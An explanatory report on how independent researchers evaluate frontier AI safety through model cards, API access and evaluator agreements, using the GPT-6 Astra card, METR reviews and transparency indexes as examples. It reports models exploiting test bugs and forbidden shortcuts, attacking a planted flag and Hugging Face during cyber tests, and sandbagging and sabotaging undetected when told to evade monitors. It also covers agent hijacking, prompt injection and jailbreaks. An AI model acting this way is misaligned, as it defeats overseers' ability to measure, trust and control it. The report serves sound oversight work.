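# Model cards, API access and academic partnerships as sources for independent AI safety research, and their limits

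## What outside researchers work from

Independent AI safety research is research by people outside an AI company on how dangerous the company's models are and how well its safeguards work. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable models on their own computers and publish only part of what they know about them, so outsiders depend on the information and access the companies provide. Researchers read the model cards and system cards in which developers describe their models. They also query the models through an API, which lets users send inputs to a model on the developer's computers and get outputs back. Some also sign research agreements that let a university or outside evaluator see more than the public does, on terms the company has to accept.

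### Why outsiders check, and who they are

The developer that wants to release a model usually also runs the tests used to decide whether release is safe. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) found that developers did most evaluation of proprietary systems in-house and disclosed methods and results selectively. Outside testing has grown since then, and the companies accept the case for it, at least in public. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says such testing is meant to validate safety claims, guard against blind spots and make risks more visible.

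AI companies can miss security flaws in their own products. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, looked for such flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product already on the market that operates websites on a user's behalf. It found two, which it at first thought were useless to an attacker. When CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, the attack worked about half the time. It let an attacker take over the computer systems that the agent had access to in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. This account comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), so the company chose to disclose it.

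Academics often start with what any customer can get. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a US government report, says researchers can probe a public-facing system without special access, though full assurance will often need the developer's cooperation. Specialist evaluators divide the work by type of risk. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists SecureBio for biological risks, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit) for automated AI research and sabotage, Apollo Research for covert and deceptive behaviour, and FAR.AI for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards.

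Governments gained access to models through voluntary agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) test new models before and after release, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. The US and UK ran their first joint test that November, on Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90% of non-expert-level cyber tasks and 36% of apprentice-level ones, and that jailbreaks drew out answers its safeguards should have stopped.

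### A document, an API account and an agreement

The system card for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is typical of the documents outside researchers work from. In it, OpenAI describes what the model can and cannot do, which safety tests the company ran, and what METR and Apollo Research found. The card is public, but readers cannot tell from it alone what OpenAI left out.

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, through an API, with access to the final version, a "railfree" version (evidently one without the usual guardrails) and the model's raw reasoning text. An ordinary account gives a researcher much less. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards on the commercial product can hide what a model can do, and that query limits can leave a tester with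 too few runs for a statistically sound result.

In October 2026, Anthropic and METR announced the most generous agreement on public record. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. By contrast, SecureBio, which reviews Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, still needs approval to publish. Anthropic also chooses which evaluators get access, which experts have raised as a problem for independence.

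OpenAI's counterpart agreement, from November 2026, covers the research labs Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promises them model checkpoints, source code, training data and talks with staff, depending on what each evaluation requires. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for reasons of feasibility, security or intellectual property.

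### What access means inside a model

A language model consists mostly of weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model processes them by computing intermediate numbers called activations, which differ from one input to the next. It then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is" it might give 0.97 to "Paris" and tiny fractions to thousands of others. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Many current models produce reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Developers often hide this text from users or replace it with a summary.

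A gradient measures how much one quantity would change if another changed slightly. If L is the model's error on a training example and w is one of its weights, the gradient is ∂L/∂w, and training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers L. A tester can apply the same calculation to the input to find which changes to a prompt would push the model hardest towards an answer it ought to refuse. This takes extra work with text, because a token cannot change by a tiny amount as a pixel's brightness can.

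Researchers classify access by how much of a model it exposes. Black-box access covers inputs and outputs only. Grey-box access adds some inside information, such as token probabilities or the raw chain of thought. White-box access includes weights, activations and gradients, which let researchers inspect the model or modify it, for instance by fine-tuning (further training on new examples). Definitions vary: Casper and colleagues count a limited view of activations as grey-box, and Charnock and colleagues place the chain of thought under black-box access. Grey-box is the more useful label for the chain of thought because ordinary API users often cannot see it.

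Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, she can pose as a conservative and as a liberal and compare the answers. If they don't differ, she can report that she found no pandering in the cases she tried. With white-box access, she can also test whether a classifier can detect the user's politics from the model's activations. If none can, she has stronger evidence that the model will not adjust its answers to suit the user's politics.

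Researchers disagree about how useful black-box access is, though less than the titles of their papers suggest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it should be the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the system under test, which a description of the system does not. Casper and colleagues call it insufficient. The two positions are compatible, because queries can prove that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can prove its absence without further assumptions. White-box methods reduce this limitation but do not remove it, since the tools for interpreting activations are imperfect.

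The type of access is not the only thing that matters. Charnock and colleagues treat information about the model and time for testing separately, and they note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A few days of deep access may well be less useful than a month of shallow access.

### Why developers hold access back

Developers restrict access for three main reasons. The first is trade secrets. An outsider may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design from token probabilities alone, and competitors would like to know these details. The second is security, because every additional person or machine with access to the weights or to details of the safeguards gives thieves another way to obtain them. The third is misuse. A helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful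 requests, would help a malicious evaluator with a cyberattack.

These worries have some basis. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and had later probed its public infrastructure, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But Casper and colleagues suspect that a developer's own employees may leak more know-how than auditors would, because AI companies often recruit from one another. Other industries manage the risk with confidentiality contracts, temporary accounts and secure rooms on the company's premises. Charnock and colleagues expect most of these measures to work for AI too, though they would take some staff time.

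The kind of access also matters. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, warn that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and that too much caution delays safety research. The warning about recall applies to publishing the weights, and much less to API accounts, which the developer can close.

### From model card to risk report

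The model card began as an answer to a narrower problem. Commercial face recognition systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, and she and her collaborators went on to document disproportionate errors for darker-skinned women, among others. Such faults came to light only after the systems were in use. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, therefore proposed that developers release each model with a record of one to two pages. They presented the idea at a conference in January 2019, hence the date that it usually carries. The record has nine sections:

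1. Model details: who built the model, when, which version and what type.
2. Intended use, including uses that are out of scope.
3. Factors that may change performance, such as demographic group, camera or lighting.
4. Metrics, and the reasons for choosing them.
5. Evaluation data.
6. Training data.
7. Quantitative analyses, with results for each group and for combinations of groups.
8. Ethical considerations.
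9. Caveats and recommendations.

One of the two worked examples Mitchell and colleagues gave was a card for a program that scores online comments for toxicity. It showed that the first version had performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and that the fifth did better. The card's entry for training data began with the word "Proprietary". The proposal did not require companies to reveal trade secrets, and it allowed basic details where full ones were impossible. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they doubted that standards could soon prevent misleading cards. They wanted third-party audits alongside the cards.

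The smile detector in their other example did one thing, but a chatbot combines a model with filters, tools and an interface, and its risks depend on all of them. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card for this reason. Meta published 22 of them to explain systems behind Facebook and Instagram, such as those that rank posts, in language for general readers. OpenAI and Anthropic instead use the name for long technical documents that cover safety tests, attempts by testers to break the safeguards, and findings from outside evaluators. Google mostly kept the name "model card", and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" for a similar purpose. The lack of a common format makes it hard to compare different companies' cards, and surveys of what the cards contain have to work around that.

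The newest source is the risk report, in which a developer argues, with evidence, how much risk its models or practices pose. METR reviewed a pilot report by Anthropic on sabotage in October 2025, another on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and sections of broader Anthropic risk reports in May, October and November 2026. A reviewer can do more with an argument than with a list of scores, because she can accept the test results and still reject a step that the developer builds on them. However, she may not see all the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 report, notes that the report relied substantially on non-public material: internal test suites, internal monitoring and a survey on the use of models inside the company. Anthropic provided summaries of the results. METR had seen some of the material through other work with Anthropic,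 and it did not review whether the omissions were appropriate.

### Four questions for any source

A reader of a model card, an API study or an evaluator's report can ask what its writers claimed, what evidence they showed, who else could repeat the test, and who decided what the public would see. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol is a good one to practise on because METR was unusually open about the answers.

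METR claimed that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled human's working time) that it completes half the time. But the model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden shortcuts, and the result depends heavily on how those attempts are scored. If they count as failures, the horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. If they count as successes, it exceeds 270 hours. If they are excluded, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR regarded none of these figures as robust, so the report does not support citing the 11.3 hours as proof that the model is safe. METR based its conclusion on other benchmark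 scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

Outsiders can repeat only part of the work. A customer with an API account could run similar tasks on the public model, but could not repeat the runs on the railfree version or read the raw chain of thought unless OpenAI gave them the same access.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text before publication. The informal understanding was that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR reports that it changed no conclusion or emphasis because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this and advised readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

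## What a model card reports and what it omits

Few outsiders get the access that METR had to GPT-5.6 Sol, and most start from the model card. OpenAI published one for Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026, the day it announced the release. The card is worth reading closely because OpenAI had good reason to be thorough. Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework, and in July OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, during a cyber test.

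### The GPT-6 Astra card, part by part

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a change log and a seven-point overview, which the company also posted separately as its *Safety overview* (2026). Five points report better behaviour or new safeguards. Another reports the rise in cyber capability and the protections OpenAI added in response. The remaining point, the only one that is plainly bad news, is that the model has become harder to monitor through its chain of thought.

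The section on data and training gives little detail. OpenAI describes the data in one sentence, as "diverse datasets" that it filtered, partly to reduce personal information. The section names no dataset and gives no figure for the amount of data or computing power. A safety researcher would want to know whether the training data contained the test questions, and whether OpenAI removed hazardous material such as laboratory protocols for viruses. In the overview, OpenAI credits part of Astra's better alignment (how far a model behaves as its developer intends) to changes in its pre-training data. Other laboratories could use that finding, but the data section does not describe the changes.

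OpenAI gives more detail on how it guards the model inside the company. It encrypts the saved versions, monitors every task in which the model uses tools, and has the monitor page a human who can stop the work. Astra also had to pass new alignment tests before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. The section does not say how long use was restricted before then, how often the monitor paged anyone, or how the internal "Astra-based models" differ from the one on sale. These gaps matter because a model that can hack or sabotage endangers its developer before any customer uses it.

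OpenAI tests responses to harmful requests with what it calls Production Benchmarks, sets of difficult conversations representative of real use. It ran them with the outer safeguards switched off and warns that the error rates do not reflect ordinary traffic. It describes the prompts in general terms but does not publish them, perhaps because they derive from users' conversations. Without the prompts and the grader's instructions, outsiders cannot tell whether they would judge the same answers safe. OpenAI also built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly, which probably disadvantages older models in any comparison with Astra.

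The card gives 95% confidence intervals for the jailbreak results. Half the jailbreak prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which is a useful control. In OpenAI's own test of prompt injection, where a web page or file contains hidden instructions to the model, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%. The card also reports a test by the security company Gray Swan, which used 1,810 attacks and put the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at 8.5%, against 27.0% for Sol. At the failure rate in OpenAI's test, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts would be only about 3% (1 − 0.9979^15 ≈ 0.031). Gray Swan evidently either used harder attacks or counted success differently, and an outsider would need the attacks themselves to find out which.

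Results in the same model card can come from systems with different safeguards. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without production safeguards, while Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards on. For several alignment tests, OpenAI reports results at maximum reasoning effort. A researcher who wants to compare or repeat results has to collect these settings for each test.

The health chapter shows how good disclosure can be. HealthBench is a public test of medical answers, and OpenAI explains how it corrects scores for length. Astra scored 68.2 on the version for clinicians, with answers averaging 3,185 characters. OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so it took off about 3.5 points and published a score of 64.7. But the HealthBench scores it first published for Astra were wrong because it had misconfigured the test, and it replaced them on 22 September. The change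 log gives neither the old scores nor the nature of the mistake, so anyone who cites a card should note the date of the version and preferably keep a copy.

In the alignment chapter, OpenAI describes several tests in enough detail for another laboratory to build something similar. One test used the hardest problems in ExploitGym, an academic hacking benchmark in which a model has to capture a hidden "flag". OpenAI planted a second flag, which a well-behaved model should leave alone, in the surrounding test infrastructure. At maximum effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted flag in 55.4% of cases. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of cases. OpenAI adds that the absence of attacks in this test does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

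Transcripts are harder to obtain. On 9 September OpenAI added excerpts from chains of thought to the card's section on metagaming, in which a model reasons about how its developer will grade or monitor it. The excerpts show what the term means, but OpenAI chose them. OpenAI also simulated how Astra would have handled more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol on a matched set of tasks. Outsiders would need the full records to check these flags. The flags depend on the chain of thought, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra puts less incriminating information there.

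Anthropic's model cards are longer than OpenAI's. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews new cards, called OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 "stingy" in *GPT 5.5* after reading Anthropic's for Mythos and Opus 4.7. A longer card can still be hard to use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms with different safeguards, so readers have to check which form each result describes. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic bases part of its risk assessment on a comparison with the earlier Claude Fable 5, so readers need both cards to examine that reasoning.

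### The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most thorough comparison across companies is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other American universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release, and 36 cover its use and effects after release. A company earns one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

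Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or supply more information, which raised the average by almost ten points, so a company's score partly reflects how much effort it put into responding.

The average score was 40.69. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. On average, companies earned 9.2 of the 34 points for inputs, 13.8 of the 30 for the model and 17.8 of the 36 for use. The Astra card's single sentence on data is thus fairly typical.

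Wan and colleagues counted an evaluation as reproducible only if the company had published the code and prompts. Twelve companies reported capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM made theirs reproducible. Four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results on release, but only IBM made such a test reproducible. No company made its safeguard tests reproducible. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which makes high benchmark scores hard to interpret.

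Five companies named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba did not. A company gets a point on this indicator for naming its evaluators, whether or not they had enough time, access or independence.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can publish nearly everything on the list. But rivals have little reason to copy IBM, which puts the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million. A company that has invested billions in a model has more to lose from disclosure. Wan and colleagues note that developers are most secretive about the models thought to have used the most computing power.

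### How much transparency fell

The best-known finding of the index is that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (the 40.69, rounded down). The two figures are not directly comparable because only nine indicators stayed the same. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and modified, split or merged others to make the remaining 36. They also deliberately made some indicators stricter. In 2024, a company could earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for.

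The companies changed too. Nine appeared in both years, and in 2025 they averaged about 49. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 and pulled the overall figure down. For eight of the nine returning companies, Wan and colleagues give enough detail to set the two years side by side:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
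| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |

The average change in the table is a fall of just under six points. The ninth company, AI21 Labs, fell slightly, to 66. About two thirds of the headline drop therefore comes from the change in which companies were scored. The six-point fall itself reflects changes in both what companies disclose and the questions used to score them. Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and company-written reports scored about twice as high on average as those the researchers compiled. Mistral's flagship also changed from a model with public weights to a closed one.

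Better evidence of a decline is that some companies stopped disclosing facts they used to publish. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs had given the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens and then stopped reporting it. Meta had stated both the number and type of chips it used, but later stated only the type. These cases do not depend on the scoring, and they support a narrower claim than the headline: several important developers disclosed less while IBM and Writer disclosed more.

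### Cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts models whose weights anyone can download, and its model cards range from a few lines to long reports. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) checked whether 100 of these cards covered each of 11 topics in detail, in passing or not at all. Over 90% included the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% included a safety evaluation and about 60% something on bias, often superficially. Only about 20% covered interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. The paper also says that safety-critical categories "often fall below 50%", which fits interpretability but not safety evaluation, so the figures for each topic are safer to cite. Model documentation also lacks a common format. Across the 100 cards and the documents for five leading models, Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different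 section names, including 97 for usage information.

In a separate exercise, Mamirov and colleagues had three language models read public documents on 50 AI models and vote on how complete the documents were. This cost less than $3, so it could be repeated often, but the paper reports no comparison of the votes with human judgement. Documentation of deceptive behaviour was the least complete, with the 50 models losing 148 of a possible 200 points on it. The ranking also differs sharply from Wan and colleagues' Transparency Index. Mamirov and colleagues put xAI among the leaders, with about 80%, although it had come joint last in the index. They gave 45% of the marks to risks and safety tests, whereas the index has 34 points for inputs such as data and computing power, so a company's rank depends partly on what is counted. Wan and colleagues had also scored an older model, Grok 3, and xAI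 had published a card for Grok 4.1 by the time of Mamirov and colleagues' study.

The largest of these samples to focus on popular models comes from *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a position paper by Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) at the machine learning conference ICML. They took the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and searched the cards for safety terms based on a US government taxonomy. Of these models, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had some safety-specific content. Terms about information security appeared in the cards of 288 models, and terms about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in those of 256. Only 21.2% of the models came with an acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may not do with a model.

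A keyword search cannot distinguish a test from a disclaimer, and Chae and colleagues complain that many cards contain only disclaimers. A warning that a model "may generate harmful content" gives a researcher no test to repeat or failure to look for. Cards also rarely disclose whether a developer trained the model on another model's outputs, so users cannot tell where the model's tendency to refuse certain requests came from. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much a card covered (R² below 0.01). The developer mattered much more. Meta's and Google's cards contained more safety terms, and Alibaba's Qwen cards contained fewer.

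Safety information may be much rarer among less popular models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) checked about 98,000 Hugging Face models for machine-readable entries that an automated inventory would use. It found a safety risk assessment for 9.76% of the models and an intended-use entry for none. Many cards do describe intended use, so the second result probably reflects how the software extracts information. The 10%, 65% and 75% in these surveys come from different samples and definitions of safety information, and none of them measures the share of cards with a safety test that an outsider could repeat.

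### Late and missing cards

In spring 2025, two leading companies released models without a model card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, in March and published a card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. In both cases, people could use the model while researchers had no official account of its safety tests, and the company justified this by its own classification of the release.

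By 2026 OpenAI was publishing the card for a flagship model on release day, as it did with Astra. This is an improvement, but outsiders still cannot comment before the release. OpenAI also adds new models and products to existing cards. It documented GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in an appendix to the Astra card on 22 September, and an agent product called dots in another appendix a week later. Someone searching for a card by product name could wrongly conclude that none exists.

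Makers of image and video generators have a worse record. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) checked whether public documents for 14 popular generators covered risks to children. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card. Among the systems with cards, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections devoted to child safety and child sexual abuse material. The paper notes that a developer may have safeguards it has not documented, but outsiders then have no documentation to check.

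### Findings that embarrass the developer

Model cards can include findings that a company would leave out if it only wanted to reassure customers. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model controls its chain of thought better than Sol did, which weakens a method the company uses to catch misbehaviour. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary text. It stresses that most of these results come from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring.

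Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Anthropic could have published the rating without the comparison. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) also corrected its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The card had described a change to the grading of one benchmark, but Anthropic had not yet made that change when it ran the tests.

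The first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 stated that the company had trained on only the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. Anthropic later corrected the card because it had also trained on the public test questions. The mistake does not affect the published scores, which now come from a semi-private set that Anthropic had not trained on. But readers of the first version could not have found the mistake, because only Anthropic knew what was in the training data.

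Unfavourable disclosures deserve more trust than favourable ones, since a company gains little by inventing them, but the company still chooses how and when to make them. Much of the worst news in the Astra card concerns Sol, and OpenAI presents it beside the new model's better results. This has an innocent explanation in the case of the planted-flag test, which OpenAI developed only after the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz makes a sharper criticism in *Claude Opus 4.8*. Anthropic's definition of a dangerous biological capability had covered significant help to attackers in general, and the company narrowed it to help that replaces scarce human experts. Anthropic called this a clarification in the card but a revision in its safety policy. Small changes of wording can matter too. Four days after its first correction to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed "all future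 models" to "all future frontier models" to match its earlier commitment, so the corrected promise covers fewer models.

### What developers leave out on purpose

Some omissions protect the public. A serious test of biological risk includes questions about steps that would help someone make a pathogen. Publishing the questions with the model's correct answers would give readers those steps, and the marking scheme would show which steps matter most. Publishing jailbreak prompts that still work would let anyone copy them. Publishing a test can also ruin it, because developers collect training text from the web and later models may learn the answers.

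Companies also have commercial and legal reasons to withhold information. Google told Wan and colleagues that details of its training data could help attackers poison it by planting harmful examples. It added that figures for computing power and model size, taken together, would help competitors and attackers reconstruct its methods. Anthropic gave the same short statement about proprietary information for 27 of the 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues suspect that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing training data, and that publishing evidence of risks could expose a company to claims from people its model has harmed.

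Biological hazards are a strong reason to withhold a test's questions and answers, but a much weaker reason to withhold its method. A developer can safely publish how many questions it asked, who wrote them, how many attempts and which tools the model had, and how human experts scored on the same questions. Security is also a weaker excuse than it may seem, since eight of the 13 companies in the index describe how they prevent theft of their models' weights. Anthropic and Google are among the eight, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

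## Checking whether a model card supports a safety claim

A developer can reach the right conclusion about a model from poor evidence. METR (2026) thought Anthropic had done so in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It relied on later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Readers of a model card can check whether the published evidence would justify a claim, but they can seldom establish whether the claim is true, because they cannot repeat most of the tests.

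### Five steps

1. Write down the claim and its threshold in the developer's own words, and note which version of the developer's policy defines the threshold.
2. Find the test that the developer offers as evidence, and spell out the reasoning that connects the result to the claim.
3. Check the number of trials, the elicitation (the effort put into getting the model's best performance), the human baseline and the version of the model.
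4. Ask what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.
5. See who ran the test and who decided what to publish about it.

The third step usually takes the most work. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, which helps a developer who wants to show that the model cannot do something dangerous. Interpreting a score requires a human baseline. A score of 40% on a virology test is reassuring if specialists score 90%, but alarming if they score 20%. The model version also matters, because a helpful-only model gives a better measure of dangerous knowledge than one that refuses to answer.

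The fourth step is easy to skip. If the developer would have drawn the same conclusion from any result, the test did not support it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR similarly asked Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence had come out differently or proved wrong.

### An example: Claude Opus 5.5 and novel weapons

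In its card for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, Anthropic judges that the model has "CB-1" but not "CB-2" capabilities. The letters stand for chemical and biological weapons. The executive summary, which is as far as many readers get, is enough for only some of the steps:

| Step | Possible from the summary? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and threshold | Yes | The full definition, which is in Anthropic's safety policy |
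| Test offered as evidence | Partly | The names of the tests and the weaknesses they exposed |
| Trials, elicitation, baseline, version | No | All four |
| Result that would have changed the conclusion | No | A score or finding that would have meant CB-2 |
| Who ran the test | Partly | Whether any outsider tested for weapons risks |

A reader should look for the missing items in the detailed chapters before accusing Anthropic of withholding them.

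Anthropic explains the thresholds most clearly in the card for Claude Mythos 5.1. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while a CB-2 model could do the work of experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. A model below CB-2 may therefore still greatly help an attacker. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still placed the model below CB-2.

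This is the narrowed definition of CB-2 that Mowshowitz criticised. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party summary, gives the older wording as help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on an updated threshold for novel weapons. Before comparing the verdicts on two models, readers should check that Anthropic used the same definition for both.

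In the summary, Anthropic argues that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the company's tests and did not improve on several of the weaknesses it had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. The verdict on Opus 5.5 therefore depends on the earlier verdict on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic held "with some uncertainty". It also depends on what "disqualifying" means. If any one of those weaknesses was enough to keep a model below CB-2, Opus 5.5 is below it too, because several remain. If only all of them together were enough, Opus 5.5 might have overcome enough of them to cross the threshold.

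Comparing a model only with its predecessor can also miss a large cumulative increase in capability. Five models in a row can each differ modestly from the one before, yet the fifth can be far more capable than the first. A developer avoids this problem by comparing each model with the threshold.

The Mythos 5.1 evaluation shows what a reader would need to know for the third step. Most of the evidence was the judgement of a small group of experts, who found the model weak in strategic judgement, original ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. Only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. A group that small can find a serious flaw in the model's advice, but it can't show how well the model would help other experts with other plans. In an automated test of RNA design, people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens.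 A larger budget might have raised the model's score. A chart of score against budget would show whether the score had levelled off.

Missing details of this kind are common in tests for biological risk. Epoch AI found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that benchmarks (sets of automatically graded questions) were the only tests in the model cards whose results a reader could clearly interpret, because developers usually publish some example questions. Benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They are easier to interpret than an expert's assessment but may be less like the work of making a weapon, so Google DeepMind's higher share does not make its evidence better.

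Anthropic comes closer to answering the fourth question on another risk. It reports in the same summary that its internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work, so a reader can at least tell what finding would have counted against the claim. The summary has no comparable figure for weapons, perhaps because "functionally replacing" an expert is hard to quantify.

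Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) states that external evaluators "including Frontier Design and METR" tested the model before release, but that sentence does not specify which risks each examined. In the model card's summary, Anthropic cites external testing to support its conclusion on AI research but mentions none in the passage on weapons. The announcement is therefore not evidence that an outsider checked the CB-2 verdict.

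From the summary alone, a researcher could report that Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 to be below its threshold for replacing rare weapons experts, mainly because the model shared weaknesses with Mythos 5.1. Claiming that tests had shown Opus 5.5 to be incapable of helping with a novel weapon would go beyond what the summary supports.

### What a clean result rules out

Many safety claims are about how often something goes wrong, and the sample size limits how well a perfect score can support them. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through 300 independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^300. At a failure rate of 1%, this is about 0.049, so a model that fails once in a hundred uses would still get a perfect score about one time in 20.

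When a test finds no failures, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the rate p at which n trials would have a 5% chance of producing none. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.99% for 300 trials. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation. If people use the model a million times a day, 300 trials without a failure do not rule out about 10,000 failures a day.

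| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit | Daily failures not excluded, at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

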